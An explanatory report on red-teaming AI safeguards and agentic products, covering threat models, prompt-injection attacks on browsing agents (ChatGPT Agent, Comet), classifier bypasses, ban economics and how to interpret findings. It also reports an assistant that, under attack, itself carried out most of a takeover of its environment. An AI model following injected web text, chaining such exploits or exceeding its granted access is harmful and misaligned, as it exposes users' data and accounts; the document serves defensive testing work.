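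Anthropic also does not connect this jailbreak to any particular document. It describes some of the other attacks as tailored to its defences, which suggests that the testers used their knowledge of the design. They may have got that knowledge from the architecture documents, but they could also have worked much of it out from the classifier scores.

### What testers do with the documents

Ordinary software security offers some support for Anthropic's hope that documents would narrow the search. In interviews for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), professional security testers overwhelmingly recommended moving from black-box towards white-box testing. They expected this to save time and money and to cover more of the system. In their field, these terms partly describe how much the customer explains beforehand, and a grey-box test often starts with a description of the system's architecture.

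In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated how much a tester could learn from descriptions alone. They studied tools that AI agents use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server publishes a name, a description and a list of inputs for each tool. The researchers wanted to know which tools were vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in outside text, such as a web page, that a model will later read.

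Their program uses a language model to infer from each tool's description where the tool's data probably comes from and what happens to it on the way. If a tool returns comments from a public website, for example, a stranger's words can reach the model. The researchers ran the program on 177 tools from 20 widely used servers, without showing it any code. They then confirmed in controlled tests that 95 of the tools were vulnerable, meaning that an attacker's text could reach the model in a form that could carry instructions. The program had flagged 94 of them.

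That is less impressive than it sounds, because the program flagged 143 of the 177 tools. Someone who picked 143 at random would have caught about 77 of the 95. A simpler program that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison flagged only 98 tools and caught 81. A tester with a week might well prefer the shorter list, and one who can't afford to miss anything would want the longer one. (The other 82 tools aren't necessarily safe. The researchers couldn't confirm a fault in them, or couldn't test them ethically.)

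For each of the 143 flagged tools, the program also described how an attack might work. After reading the source code, the researchers judged 35 of these scenarios (24.5%) implausible. The attacker's instructions were often lost because the tool, as part of its normal work, summarised the outside text or reduced it to a number or status code. Deliberate defences were rarely the reason. The tool descriptions explained what a tool was for but often left out what it returned. Such documents are therefore a good guide to where to test, but much less reliable for judging whether a tool is vulnerable.

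Documents also help testers decide what counts as a failure. Suppose a tester persuades a chatbot to explain how a dangerous disease spreads. That may be a serious breach or an ordinary biology lesson, and a public policy that forbids "helping to create biological weapons" isn't specific enough to tell which. A tester with the detailed policy can check whether it forbids the answer. If it does, a safeguard has failed and engineers need to fix it. If the policy permits the answer but an expert considers it dangerous, the safeguards may be working perfectly and the company needs to change the policy.

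A company's claims about its safeguards give testers something specific to refute. One common measure is a filter's recall, the share of harmful requests that it catches. If a company reports 99% recall in some category, a tester can write 200 new harmful requests and expect about two to get through. If 12 get through, the claim is almost certainly wrong for requests of that kind, since a filter with 99% recall would miss 12 or more only about once in a million such tests. Without the claim, the tester wouldn't know whether a 6% failure rate would surprise the company. The company may reply, perhaps correctly, that its own test used different requests, but it will still have learned that its figure doesn't apply to the tester's requests.

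Finally, architecture documents show how components connect. A tester can trace a piece of text through the design and see which filters check it at each step. The configuration faults that AISI found at OpenAI let material bypass the filters. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent partly to learn how the system fitted together before attacking the released product.

### How documents can mislead

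Testers who get a good description of one part of a system may neglect the rest. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem, the effect of the instructions given to red teamers. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some didn't define harm, while others listed many categories with criteria for each.

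The researchers then ran an experiment with AI models as the attackers. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI, and had a model rewrite each one in nine versions, each naming one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. The same attacking model produced 100 attack prompts from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers used them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

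More precise instructions often made the attacks less successful. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with the broadest wording to 12.5% with the narrowest, and for autonomy from 19.2% to 15.3%. For psychological harm, however, the narrowest wording was the most successful, at 22.7%. The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. On average, changing the harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target.

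Success was lower with explicit definitions of harm (15.1%) than without them (18.7%), which doesn't support the hope that a detailed policy will make testers more effective. But Feffer and colleagues didn't vary the definitions separately. Some of the five original texts had them and some didn't, so another difference between the texts may explain the result.

The attackers in this experiment were also programs, whereas the testers at AISI and CAISI were people, who can ignore a briefing and follow a hunch. And the experiment measured how often attacks worked, not how many faults testers overlook. Still, it suggests that if a company gives testers a long document about its biology filters and they report no problems with its cybersecurity filters, the company has learned very little about the cybersecurity filters. As a precaution, the company could have some testers start without the documents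 and read them later, though this takes time that testers may not have.

A document can also be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an AI-based checker to compare 19,200 descriptions of MCP tools with the code behind them. The checker judged 9.93% of the descriptions, about 1,900, to be inconsistent with the code. Descriptions that overstated what the code did were especially common. Some mismatches may be deliberate, but others can arise when developers change the code and forget to update the description. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports 3,449 cases where the explanation of a tool's input was wrong, in a collection of 10,831 servers.

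These tools come from many separate developers, and a large AI company may well keep better records. There seems to be no comparable figure for safeguard documents, but safeguards change quickly during testing. OpenAI kept strengthening its prototypes while AISI was attacking them, so a design document from May could easily have been out of date by July.

Overclaims in the documentation are easier for a tester to handle than omissions. If the architecture document describes a filter for uploaded files that the build lacks, a tester who checks will discover this and can report it as a finding. An undocumented feature is more dangerous because a tester who works from the documents has no reason to look for it.

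Testers can upload a forbidden file and see what happens, but they usually can't discover by experiment what was in the training data, or whether the company's own tests produced a more worrying result than the one it shared. Charnock and colleagues note that the information outside evaluators receive is often unverifiable. Sometimes a developer offers an attestation, a formal statement that a fact is true. OpenAI, for example, attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. An attestation puts the company on record, which should discourage false statements, but an assessor who relies on it still hasn't seen the evidence.

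### Has anyone measured the effect?

Both companies believe their documents helped, and AISI agreed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, but none of them measured the benefit. No team attacked the same safeguards without the documents, and the teams that had them also had helpful-only models, months of time and regular meetings with the developers. Any of these other advantages could explain much of their success.

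No published study appears to have compared testers of an AI safeguard with and without its documentation. The closest controlled experiment concerns ordinary software. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) asked 24 master's students questions about the security of two applications. Every student had the source code and a short written description of each application. For one of the two, each student also had a diagram of how data moved through the system, with notes on its security features and links to the relevant code.

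The students scored 6.75 out of 9 on average with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a 41% improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the questions were about facts of the applications, such as which service handles authorisation and whether certain connections use encryption. The notes on the diagram covered such facts, so some students may simply have read off the answers. Finding a fault that the developers don't know about is much harder, and it won't be marked on a diagram. The students were also near-beginners, who may need a diagram more than AISI's specialists do.

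In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) varied the information given to AI agents working on software flaws that had no public solution. In some runs, the agents also got hints about where in the source code to look. The hints raised the agents' repair scores by between 0.11 and 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, in three of the five software environments, and made no difference in the other two. This fits the idea that documents help by narrowing the search, and that the benefit depends heavily on the problem. But the scores only measure repair. An agent that repairs a flaw more easily with a hint might not have found it any sooner with an architecture document.

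A company could test the effect of documentation directly by randomly dividing equally skilled testers into two groups and giving both the same build, access and time, but giving the documents to only one group. It would then count the faults each group found, both in total and in the parts of the system that the documents don't mention. If the group with documents found more faults overall but fewer in the undocumented parts, then the documents help testers find faults but also mislead them about where to look.

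The experiment would need many teams of testers to give a convincing result. AISI's work with OpenAI produced little more than a dozen reports in about four months. If one team found 12 faults and another found 18, luck alone could explain the difference, because two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart more than a third of the time. Companies are understandably reluctant to show confidential designs to many people, but they could reduce that problem by running the experiment on a safeguard they have already retired, since a leak of its documents would do much less harm.

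## How testers take the attacker's position on a new feature

An attacker reads a feature's manual to work out what the feature makes possible beyond its intended use. A tester who wants to find the faults first has to read it the same way. Testers need to be methodical about this, because the list of possible uses is open-ended.

### Who attacks, and what they can reach

Testers usually start with a threat model. For a single feature, it should cover who the attackers are, what they want, what they can access and what they know.

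The attacker can be the user or someone else. When UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse, it played a user seeking forbidden help. With an agent that browses the web, the user is often the victim, and the attacker is a stranger who wrote something on a page the agent reads. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which presents a system for red teaming agents, calls these the direct and indirect threat models. A product can do well against one and badly against the other. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

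*Mind the Web* (2025) gives an example of an indirect threat model. The attacker can post comments, place adverts, or send emails and documents that the agent may read, but can't change the agent's code or the user's request, or see the agent's reasoning. The user has handed over the task and isn't watching.

Some attackers can learn private information without writing anything hostile. *AgentTell* (2026) describes a threat model in which an agent learns a private fact about its user on one website, such as which bank they use, and then visits another site. The user has told the agent not to reveal personal details, but the second site's owner may still be able to infer the fact from the agent's activity there, using only the site's access log. A tester whose threat model covers only malicious instructions would not look for this kind of leak.

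| Attacker | What they want | What they can reach | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user | Help with something forbidden, such as sending spam | The chat window and, through it, the agent's tools | Their own conversation with the agent |
| A stranger who writes web content | The user's data, or an action in the user's name | Comments, adverts, emails and shared documents | Public documents, but not the agent's reasoning |
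| The owner of an ordinary website | Private facts about visitors | Their own site | What the agent does on that site |

The attacker's goals also determine which tests to run. *SPIDES* (2026), a proposed defence for browser agents, separates confidentiality attacks, which extract data, from integrity attacks, which take actions in the user's account. If testers check only for stolen data, they may miss an attacker who deletes the account. NIST reports that CAISI's staff found a similar gap in AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents, so they added tasks in which the attacker tries to run code remotely, copy a database or send automated phishing messages.

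Threat models also contain assumptions about what is safe. *SPIDES* trusts the browser, the agent's software, the model and its provider, and the operators of websites on a list the user keeps. These assumptions are sensible for a defence against prompt injection, but someone testing a whole product should test them too.

### The developer's question and the attacker's

A developer wants to know whether a feature works as described. Suppose a company promises that its shopping assistant will ask before it buys anything. The obvious test is to give it 100 shopping tasks and count how often it asks. An attacker is more interested in what the assistant does without asking. Even an assistant that asks all 100 times in the developer's test might start a free trial that later becomes a paid subscription, or change the delivery address so that the next order goes to someone else.

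Testers can make the attacker's question manageable by tracing how data moves through the system. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, applies this method to browsers with built-in agents. It divides the system into trust zones, areas whose data the software should keep apart or handle differently: the agent's conversation, the servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Every tool the agent has can move data from one zone to another, and four of these movements can cause harm.

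| Movement | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text enters the conversation | The agent reads a web page | The agent repeats false information or follows a stranger's instructions |
| Private data enters the conversation | The agent opens the user's inbox | The data may reach the company that runs the model |
| The conversation changes the user's accounts or browser | The agent logs in somewhere or adds to the browsing history | The user's records are wrong, or the user is in the wrong account |
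| The conversation affects outside requests | The agent opens a new web address | Someone outside may see the data |

An agent's abilities are more dangerous in combination. If it can read outside text, that text alone can mislead the user. If it can also make outside requests, a stranger may be able to obtain the conversation, and if it can read the user's accounts as well, the stranger may obtain private data from them. A tester can therefore mark which of these three abilities each tool provides, then look for ordinary tasks that use all three. This is much quicker than trying to imagine every possible attack.

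Trail of Bits applied this model to several agentic browsers and found working attacks in every category it tried: manipulation, data theft and lasting changes to the user's data. It didn't name the products because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders can't check how common the faults were.

### A browsing assistant as an example

The table shows a short manual for a hypothetical assistant that a company is about to release. The assistant browses the web while logged in to the user's accounts. For each sentence of the manual, the table gives one question a developer might ask and one an attacker might ask.

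| Manual | Developer's question | Attacker's question |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant can use any site where you are logged in." | Can it open the calendar without a new login? | Can it open the bank during a calendar task? |
| "It reads pages, fills in forms and clicks buttons." | Does it complete the hotel booking? | Who else has written text on those pages? |
| "It remembers useful details for later." | Does it recall that the user is vegetarian? | Can a web page add something to its memory? |
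| "It asks before it buys anything or sends a message." | Does it ask every time? | What can it change without buying or sending? |
| "You can share a finished task through a link." | Does the link open? | Does the link reveal private pages the assistant read along the way? |

The tester then needs to turn these questions into tests with clear results. Most of the questions concern five topics: whose content reaches the assistant, whose authority it uses, what it can send out, which checks cover its actions, and what it changes in older features.

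A web page often contains text from many people. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists malicious sites, third-party content embedded in other pages, and user reviews as places where hostile instructions can appear. For a hotel booking, the tester would list the hotel, the booking site, its advertisers, everyone who left a review, and anyone whose email the assistant might open, then check whether any of them can change the task. Good evidence would come from pairs of runs that are identical except for a stranger's text, with a full record of what the assistant did. It may be fine for the assistant to mention the text in its summary, but if it opens an account that it never touches in runs without that text, it has probably followed the text as an instruction. An agent's behaviour varies, so the tester needs to repeat each pair several times.

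It is harder to tell from the manual what the assistant has the authority to do. A website generally treats a logged-in browser as the user, whoever is controlling it, so the assistant can do everything the user can unless the company has restricted it. A tester would ask whether an assistant booking a restaurant can also get into the user's bank account, and whether its access ends when the task does. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes a lack of access control as the most common failure in the agents the company's red team assessed. Several held one person's credentials but would respond to anybody authorised to use the internal network. To check the browsing assistant for this, the tester could give it a task that needs one account and record which other accounts and actions remain available. The accounts should be test accounts, so that a successful attack harms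 nobody. According to *OpenAI*, the security firm ControlPlane's account of its work, the outside testers of OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, Operator, used mock infrastructure for this reason.

The manual mentions forms and messages as ways information can leave, but Trail of Bits counts any tool that can make a web request, because the request itself can carry data. A tester can put invented facts into the test accounts and search all outgoing traffic for them. This should catch the simplest leaks, but it would miss those that *AgentTell* describes, where the agent's behaviour reveals a fact.

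To look for behavioural leaks, the tester could make two accounts that differ only in the user's bank. The assistant does the same task 20 times, each time with an account chosen at random, and someone who sees only the outside site's log guesses which account the assistant used. Chance alone should give about 10 correct guesses. A score of 18 or more would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 tests, so it would be strong evidence of a leak, even if the bank's name never appeared in the traffic.

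The assistant is supposed to ask before it buys or sends anything, which requires a check that recognises when it's about to do so. *SPIDES* points out that a click may follow a link, send a request to another site or delete an account, depending on the button and the code behind it. A tester therefore needs to know whether the check receives only "click", or the button's label, or the likely effect. For each important action, the log should show which checks ran, what information each received and what result it returned. If an action went through and no check ran, that's a fault even if nothing bad happened this time.

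User approval is one safeguard, but users may not understand what they are approving. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) raises this problem because hidden parts of a page can trigger actions. It also argues that even a 1% failure rate is too high for prompt-based defences when an agent can use financial or communication services. If 10,000 people's assistants read the same hostile page, about 100 attacks would succeed at that rate unless another safeguard stopped them.

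OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Agent show why testers should examine each type of action separately. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. For financial transactions, the figure was 100%. An attacker who reads both figures will be more interested in other types of action, where the agent may act without asking.

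A new feature can also make an old one dangerous. Memory was fairly safe when it drew only on the user's conversations. Once the assistant reads strangers' web pages, text from those pages might end up in memory and affect a task weeks later, or an attacker might use a page to extract what is already there. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with memory switched off because it was worried about extraction. For the imaginary assistant, the tester would rerun the older tests of memory and sharing with browsing switched on, and look for any written on the assumption that only the user can write to memory.

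Connections to other services create a similar problem. SecurityWeek describes a flaw in a ChatGPT agent feature that the security company Zenity found after launch and disclosed on 4 June 2026. An attacker could start an agent out of the user's sight, with access to services the user had already connected. OpenAI fixed the flaw by 8 June. These users had presumably agreed to let ChatGPT use the services, but not to let an attacker's agent use them. Testers might have found the flaw before release by asking what an agent could do with permissions users had already granted.

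Even this short manual suggests more tests than most teams have time to run. A sensible tester would start with tasks that combine text from strangers, private data and a way to send that data out, such as reading the inbox and then looking something up online. The share link could come next, since checking it takes only a few minutes.

### How CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It combined a research tool, a remote browser that could click and type, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI warned in the system card that prompt injection could do more damage than in its earlier products, because the agent had more tools available at once.

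The card also shows that the model itself was weak against attacks that tried to make it fetch private data. It resisted these only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the older Operator, which ran on the o3 model. It did better at ignoring hostile or irrelevant instructions, succeeding in 99.5% of artificial examples on text pages and 95% of visual-browser scenarios based on earlier red teaming. These figures are for the model alone. A good score for the product depended heavily on the safeguards OpenAI had added around it: monitors, confirmations, tight limits on the terminal's network access, and a watch mode that paused work on sensitive sites when the user stopped supervising.

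Several cybersecurity organisations tested the product for prompt injection during development. OpenAI didn't publish the details of their attacks, to avoid helping future attackers. CAISI's team, which had expertise in both cybersecurity and agents, used early access to learn the architecture and then red-teamed the released product.

According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems the agent could access in a user's session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. Both vulnerabilities were in conventional software, and CAISI at first thought they could not be exploited because OpenAI's other security measures blocked them.

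After more analysis, the team got around those measures by combining the two vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection. The complete attack worked about half the time. The team had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial mistake to OpenAI's engineers, whereas OpenAI attributes it to CAISI. OpenAI's version is the better source, though it is also the only detailed one. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

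A tester who rates each fault separately may dismiss one that is half of a serious attack. But keeping every minor fault leaves many combinations to check, since 12 faults make 66 possible pairs, not counting groups of three. A map of how data moves through the system can help by showing which faults could supply what another one needs. CAISI also needed people from both fields, because a web security specialist might have dismissed the two software faults and a prompt-injection specialist might never have found them.

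A success rate of about 50% is serious when the same hostile text can reach many users. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, so the true rate could be well above or below half.

OpenAI also does not say how long the vulnerabilities were in the public product. Early access may have helped CAISI find them sooner, but people were already using ChatGPT Agent when CAISI began attacking it. A company that wants protection from the first day has to let testers attack the complete product before release, as well as study its design.

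### The Comet audit

Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, hired Trail of Bits to attack Comet before its launch. Comet is a browser with an assistant that can read pages and act on them. Trail of Bits did the audit in April 2025 and published its account in February 2026 as *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*.

The testers started with two trust zones: the user's computer, which held cookies, browser profiles and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. They then looked at how the assistant's tools moved data between the two. Because the tools could fetch pages, control the browser and search its history, the testers suspected that a hostile page might use them to get private data out of the user's accounts or to act in the user's name.

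The testers confirmed the danger to private data by building several attacks with four prompt-injection techniques. Each attack could extract a user's emails from Gmail when the user asked for a summary of a hostile page. Perplexity's security lead said the work helped the company find and fix these vulnerabilities before launch.

This is good evidence that the method finds real faults, although both companies had a commercial interest in presenting the audit as a success. The published attacks all aimed to steal email, so they are much better evidence about that risk than about unwanted actions in a user's accounts. They were also published without success rates. One attack stopped working after the testers made a trivial change to its wording, so a single failed attempt is very weak evidence of safety.

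Fixing the attacks that testers find doesn't prevent every attack of the same kind. *Building Browser Agents* cites later research by the security team at Brave, a rival browser company, which found that text on a web page could still make Comet act on other sites, including email and banking.

Newer models resist such attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's own 2026 tests, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers will also study the product before choosing their methods. A model that never follows a stranger's instructions could still have too much access, leak facts through its behaviour, or run on software with ordinary faults.

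### Working without the manual

The method above is limited because a tester who derives every question from the manual will mostly test what the manual covers. Ahmad and colleagues leave some room for other questions, since they describe their lists of test questions as illustrative and want red teamers to help shape them.

As a simple safeguard, testers can compare the manual with what the product does. A tester uses the product for a few hours and records every tool it calls, every outside address it contacts and everything it stores. Anything in the record that isn't in the manual goes on the list of things to test. This won't reveal a feature that stays inactive during those hours, but it takes little effort or imagination.

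A company can also have one group work without the documents, which aren't always necessary for a successful attack. Mondaq's *We Red-Teamed An Agentic AI System. It Helped Us* describes how professional assessors attacked a consumer assistant using only its ordinary chat window. They gained complete control of the environment the assistant ran in and could use it to attack other users of the same platform. The assistant carried out most of the attack itself, because its makers had configured it to act independently and be resourceful. This is the assessors' own account of a product they don't name, and a better-protected product would presumably have held out longer.

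Two groups can also give a rough idea of how many faults remain. Suppose the group with documents finds 12 faults and the group without them finds 10, with six on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's 12, so perhaps it finds half of all faults, which would make the total about 20. Together the groups found 16, which leaves about four.

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two samples are independent, which they probably aren't here. Both groups will tend to find the easy faults, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The documents may lead one group to test different parts of the system, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. With so few faults, chance also has a large effect on the estimate.

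A careful tester should not base a release decision on such an estimate, but if the two lists barely overlap, there are probably many more faults to find.

If a company can't afford two groups, or the deadline is short, one group can at least write down its own questions before reading the documents, because it's hard to ignore them after reading them.

Automated attackers can also work without the developer's documentation, since they can learn from which attacks succeed. OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent by rewarding the model for successful prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a later automated red teamer that OpenAI built to find vulnerabilities before wider deployment. These programs can try far more attacks than people can, but an attacker that learns from success may keep using the same kind of attack.

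Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. So testers should group their findings by the underlying fault and the route the data took. A thousand successful attacks through product reviews may amount to one finding, and they leave the memory, the share link and the user's other accounts untested.

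## What a finding made with inside knowledge shows about real attackers

Testers who know how the safeguards work, or who test with account bans turned off, will find some faults that an ordinary attacker would probably miss. The company still has to decide how urgent those faults are, which depends on how much of the testers' success came from advantages that attackers don't have.

The argument for informed testing comes from cryptography. In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Applied to AI safeguards, the argument has three steps:

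1. A safeguard should hold against someone who knows its design.
2. Attackers can learn the design by probing the product, from a leak or from published documents.
3. Testers who know the design can therefore stand in for the strongest attacker.

This is a good reason to give testers the documents, but every step needs qualifying before it can show what their findings mean.

### A classifier has no key

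The secret part of a cipher, its key, is small, random and easy to replace. Someone who knows the design of a good cipher with a 128-bit key still has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys to try. If the key leaks, the owner generates a new one and keeps the design.

A classifier has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. It has learned from examples to recognise harmful text, and nobody knows how many harmful requests it would miss or can calculate how long an attacker would need to find one. The company can keep the classifier's threshold secret, but if it lowers the threshold after a leak, the classifier will also block more innocent requests. The company can retrain the classifier, but the new one may have the same blind spots if it learns from similar examples.

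Replacing a classifier can have side effects that changing a cipher's key does not. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against cyber misuse. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past those safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and the model returned on 1 July. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests.

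Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that's right, no company can fully meet Kerckhoffs's standard. A more realistic requirement is that knowing the design shouldn't make an attack easy. Secrecy can still help by delaying attackers, but a company that depends on it will be vulnerable once the design leaks.

### What attackers can learn for themselves

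Companies publish a good deal about their safeguards, so an attacker can learn the order in which some of them run and roughly what they block without any special access. Anthropic has described the two-stage design of its newer classifiers, in which a probe that takes little compute screens all traffic using the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic has also published a detailed list of the cyber requests that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block.

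Attackers can learn more by probing the product. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the product notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker therefore learns that a classifier stopped the request, which is more than many products reveal. But the notification doesn't include the classifier's score, so an attacker will probably need more attempts to improve an attack than a tester who can see the score.

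Leaks are harder to assess. Charnock and colleagues consider them unlikely, but point out that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge of one company's systems to another.

The strongest attackers probably know much of the design but not everything the best-informed testers know. OpenAI says some of the failures UK AISI found with its special access would be much harder for malicious users to encounter.

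In other ways, testers are weaker than attackers. A test team is small and eventually stops, whereas attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale and can share what they learn. Informed testers are a useful substitute for a strong attacker, but attackers may be able to do more than the testers' results show.

### What moderation flags cost an attacker

UK AISI's late attacks on OpenAI's safeguards triggered many moderation flags during development, and a real attacker could have lost many accounts as a result. OpenAI published no numbers, so the numbers that follow are invented.

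If developing an attack triggers 600 flags and the company bans an account after 20, the attacker needs 30 accounts. At $50 each for a subscription, a phone number and some time, the accounts cost $1,500, which might discourage a hobbyist but not a criminal group.

The company can raise the attacker's cost by linking accounts that share payment details or send similar prompts. If it recognises the attacker from the third account onwards and then bans each account after five flags, the attacker needs 114 accounts, which cost $5,700. The first two accounts receive 40 flags, and the other 560 flags use up 112 more accounts. An attacker without AISI's inside knowledge would probably also make more failed attempts. With three times as many flags, the attacker would need 90 accounts even under the simple rule.

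However, innocent users trigger flags too. A biologist who sends 50 messages a day, 1% of which the system wrongly flags, will reach 20 flags in 40 days. The company may therefore let old flags expire or have staff review an account before banning it, and both give attackers more attempts before a ban.

Flags also mainly affect the person who develops the attack. If the finished method triggers few flags and its inventor posts it online, other people can each use it from a single account. A company that relies on bans needs to know how many flags an attack triggers during development and how many it triggers per use.

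### Finding an attack and using one

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that makes a similar distinction. It scores each jailbreak on four measures:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different tasks the same technique works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack;
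- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

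Capability gain was also the main issue in the Amazon case. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the exploit task on other models, all of them could do it, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. That suggests the bypass added very little to what attackers could already do, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

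Inside knowledge mostly affects discoverability. A technique that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester keeps confidential, scores 0 on that measure. That score is reasonable for now, but it could rise to the maximum the day somebody publishes the technique. A company should therefore also work out what the level would be if everyone knew the technique, and fix the fault quickly if that level is high.

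### Three hard cases

Suppose a tester reads a monitor's chain of thought, learns what leads it to classify a request as harmless, and uses this to write an attack. If the attack also works from an ordinary account, where the monitor's reasoning is hidden, the product has a real fault, because an attacker could use the same attack without seeing the reasoning the tester needed to find it.

Attackers without inside knowledge may still find a fault that was found with it, even if the company believes none would. If each serious attacker has only a 1% chance of finding the fault, and they work independently, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will succeed. The company could ask uninformed testers to try to rediscover the fault, which can show that it is easy to find. But if ten testers tried and failed, each attacker's chance could still be as high as 26%, so the test can't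 show that leaving the fault in place is safe.

A fault that a tester could reach only with bans suspended is harder to judge. If all the flags came while the tester was developing the attack and the finished version triggers none, bans only make the attack harder to discover, and the company should treat it like the attack on the monitor. If every use triggers flags, bans may limit the harm. Suppose each dangerous answer triggers five flags and the company bans an account after 20. An attacker then gets four answers per account. That limit may be tolerable if the attacker needs 200 answers, but not if one is enough.

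The company should repeat the attack with bans on and record what the attacker gets before losing the account. If it reviews flagged accounts only once a day, an attacker may have everything they need before the review. If bans stop the attack, the company should record that this protection depends on them and retest it whenever the ban system changes.

The last case is a fault in a checkpoint that differs from the released model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a test of 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the released version.

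A fault in a checkpoint is a reason to test the released model, and the tester can start with the same attack. If the attack worked in 60 of 200 attempts on the checkpoint and works in 6 of 200 on the released model, later changes have reduced the fault but not removed it. If it never works in 200 attempts on the released model, the true success rate for that wording is probably below about 1.5%. The tester should also vary the wording, because the company may have trained the model on the original prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

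If a checkpoint can plan a dangerous experiment, the company should assume that the released model can too, because refusal training may hide an ability without removing it. The next round of training is much more likely to fix a checkpoint's failure to refuse than to remove such an ability. A good result can also go out of date, since later training or a new tool may introduce a fault that the checkpoint didn't have.

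Fable 5 kept its name but had different classifiers in July than at its launch in June, so an attack's success rate in June may not apply to the July version. Tests can also pair a product's safeguards with a different model. SC Media reports that a firm called 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with Opus 4.8 running behind Fable's safeguards, and failed. This is some evidence that the safeguards work, but Fable 5 might have given different answers, and the filters might not have caught them all.

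People occasionally disagree about which model a tester attacked. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5. This mistake is easy to make because the product passes blocked requests to an older model.

### What "nothing found" supports

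When a team finds a flaw using inside knowledge, that is weaker evidence that ordinary attackers could find it too. Inside knowledge also makes it more informative when a skilled team finds nothing, because an equally skilled attacker without the design documents, and at risk of being banned, would probably have found nothing in the same time. The main exception is when the team neglected the weak part of the system because of what it read in the documents.

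How reassuring this is also depends on how common faults are. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so it's reasonable to assume before a test begins that a new system probably has a fault. The table starts from a 90% chance of a serious fault and shows how much a negative result should change that estimate.

| Chance that the test would find the fault, if there is one | Chance of a fault after the test finds nothing |
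|---|---|
| 20% | 88% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 99% | 8% |

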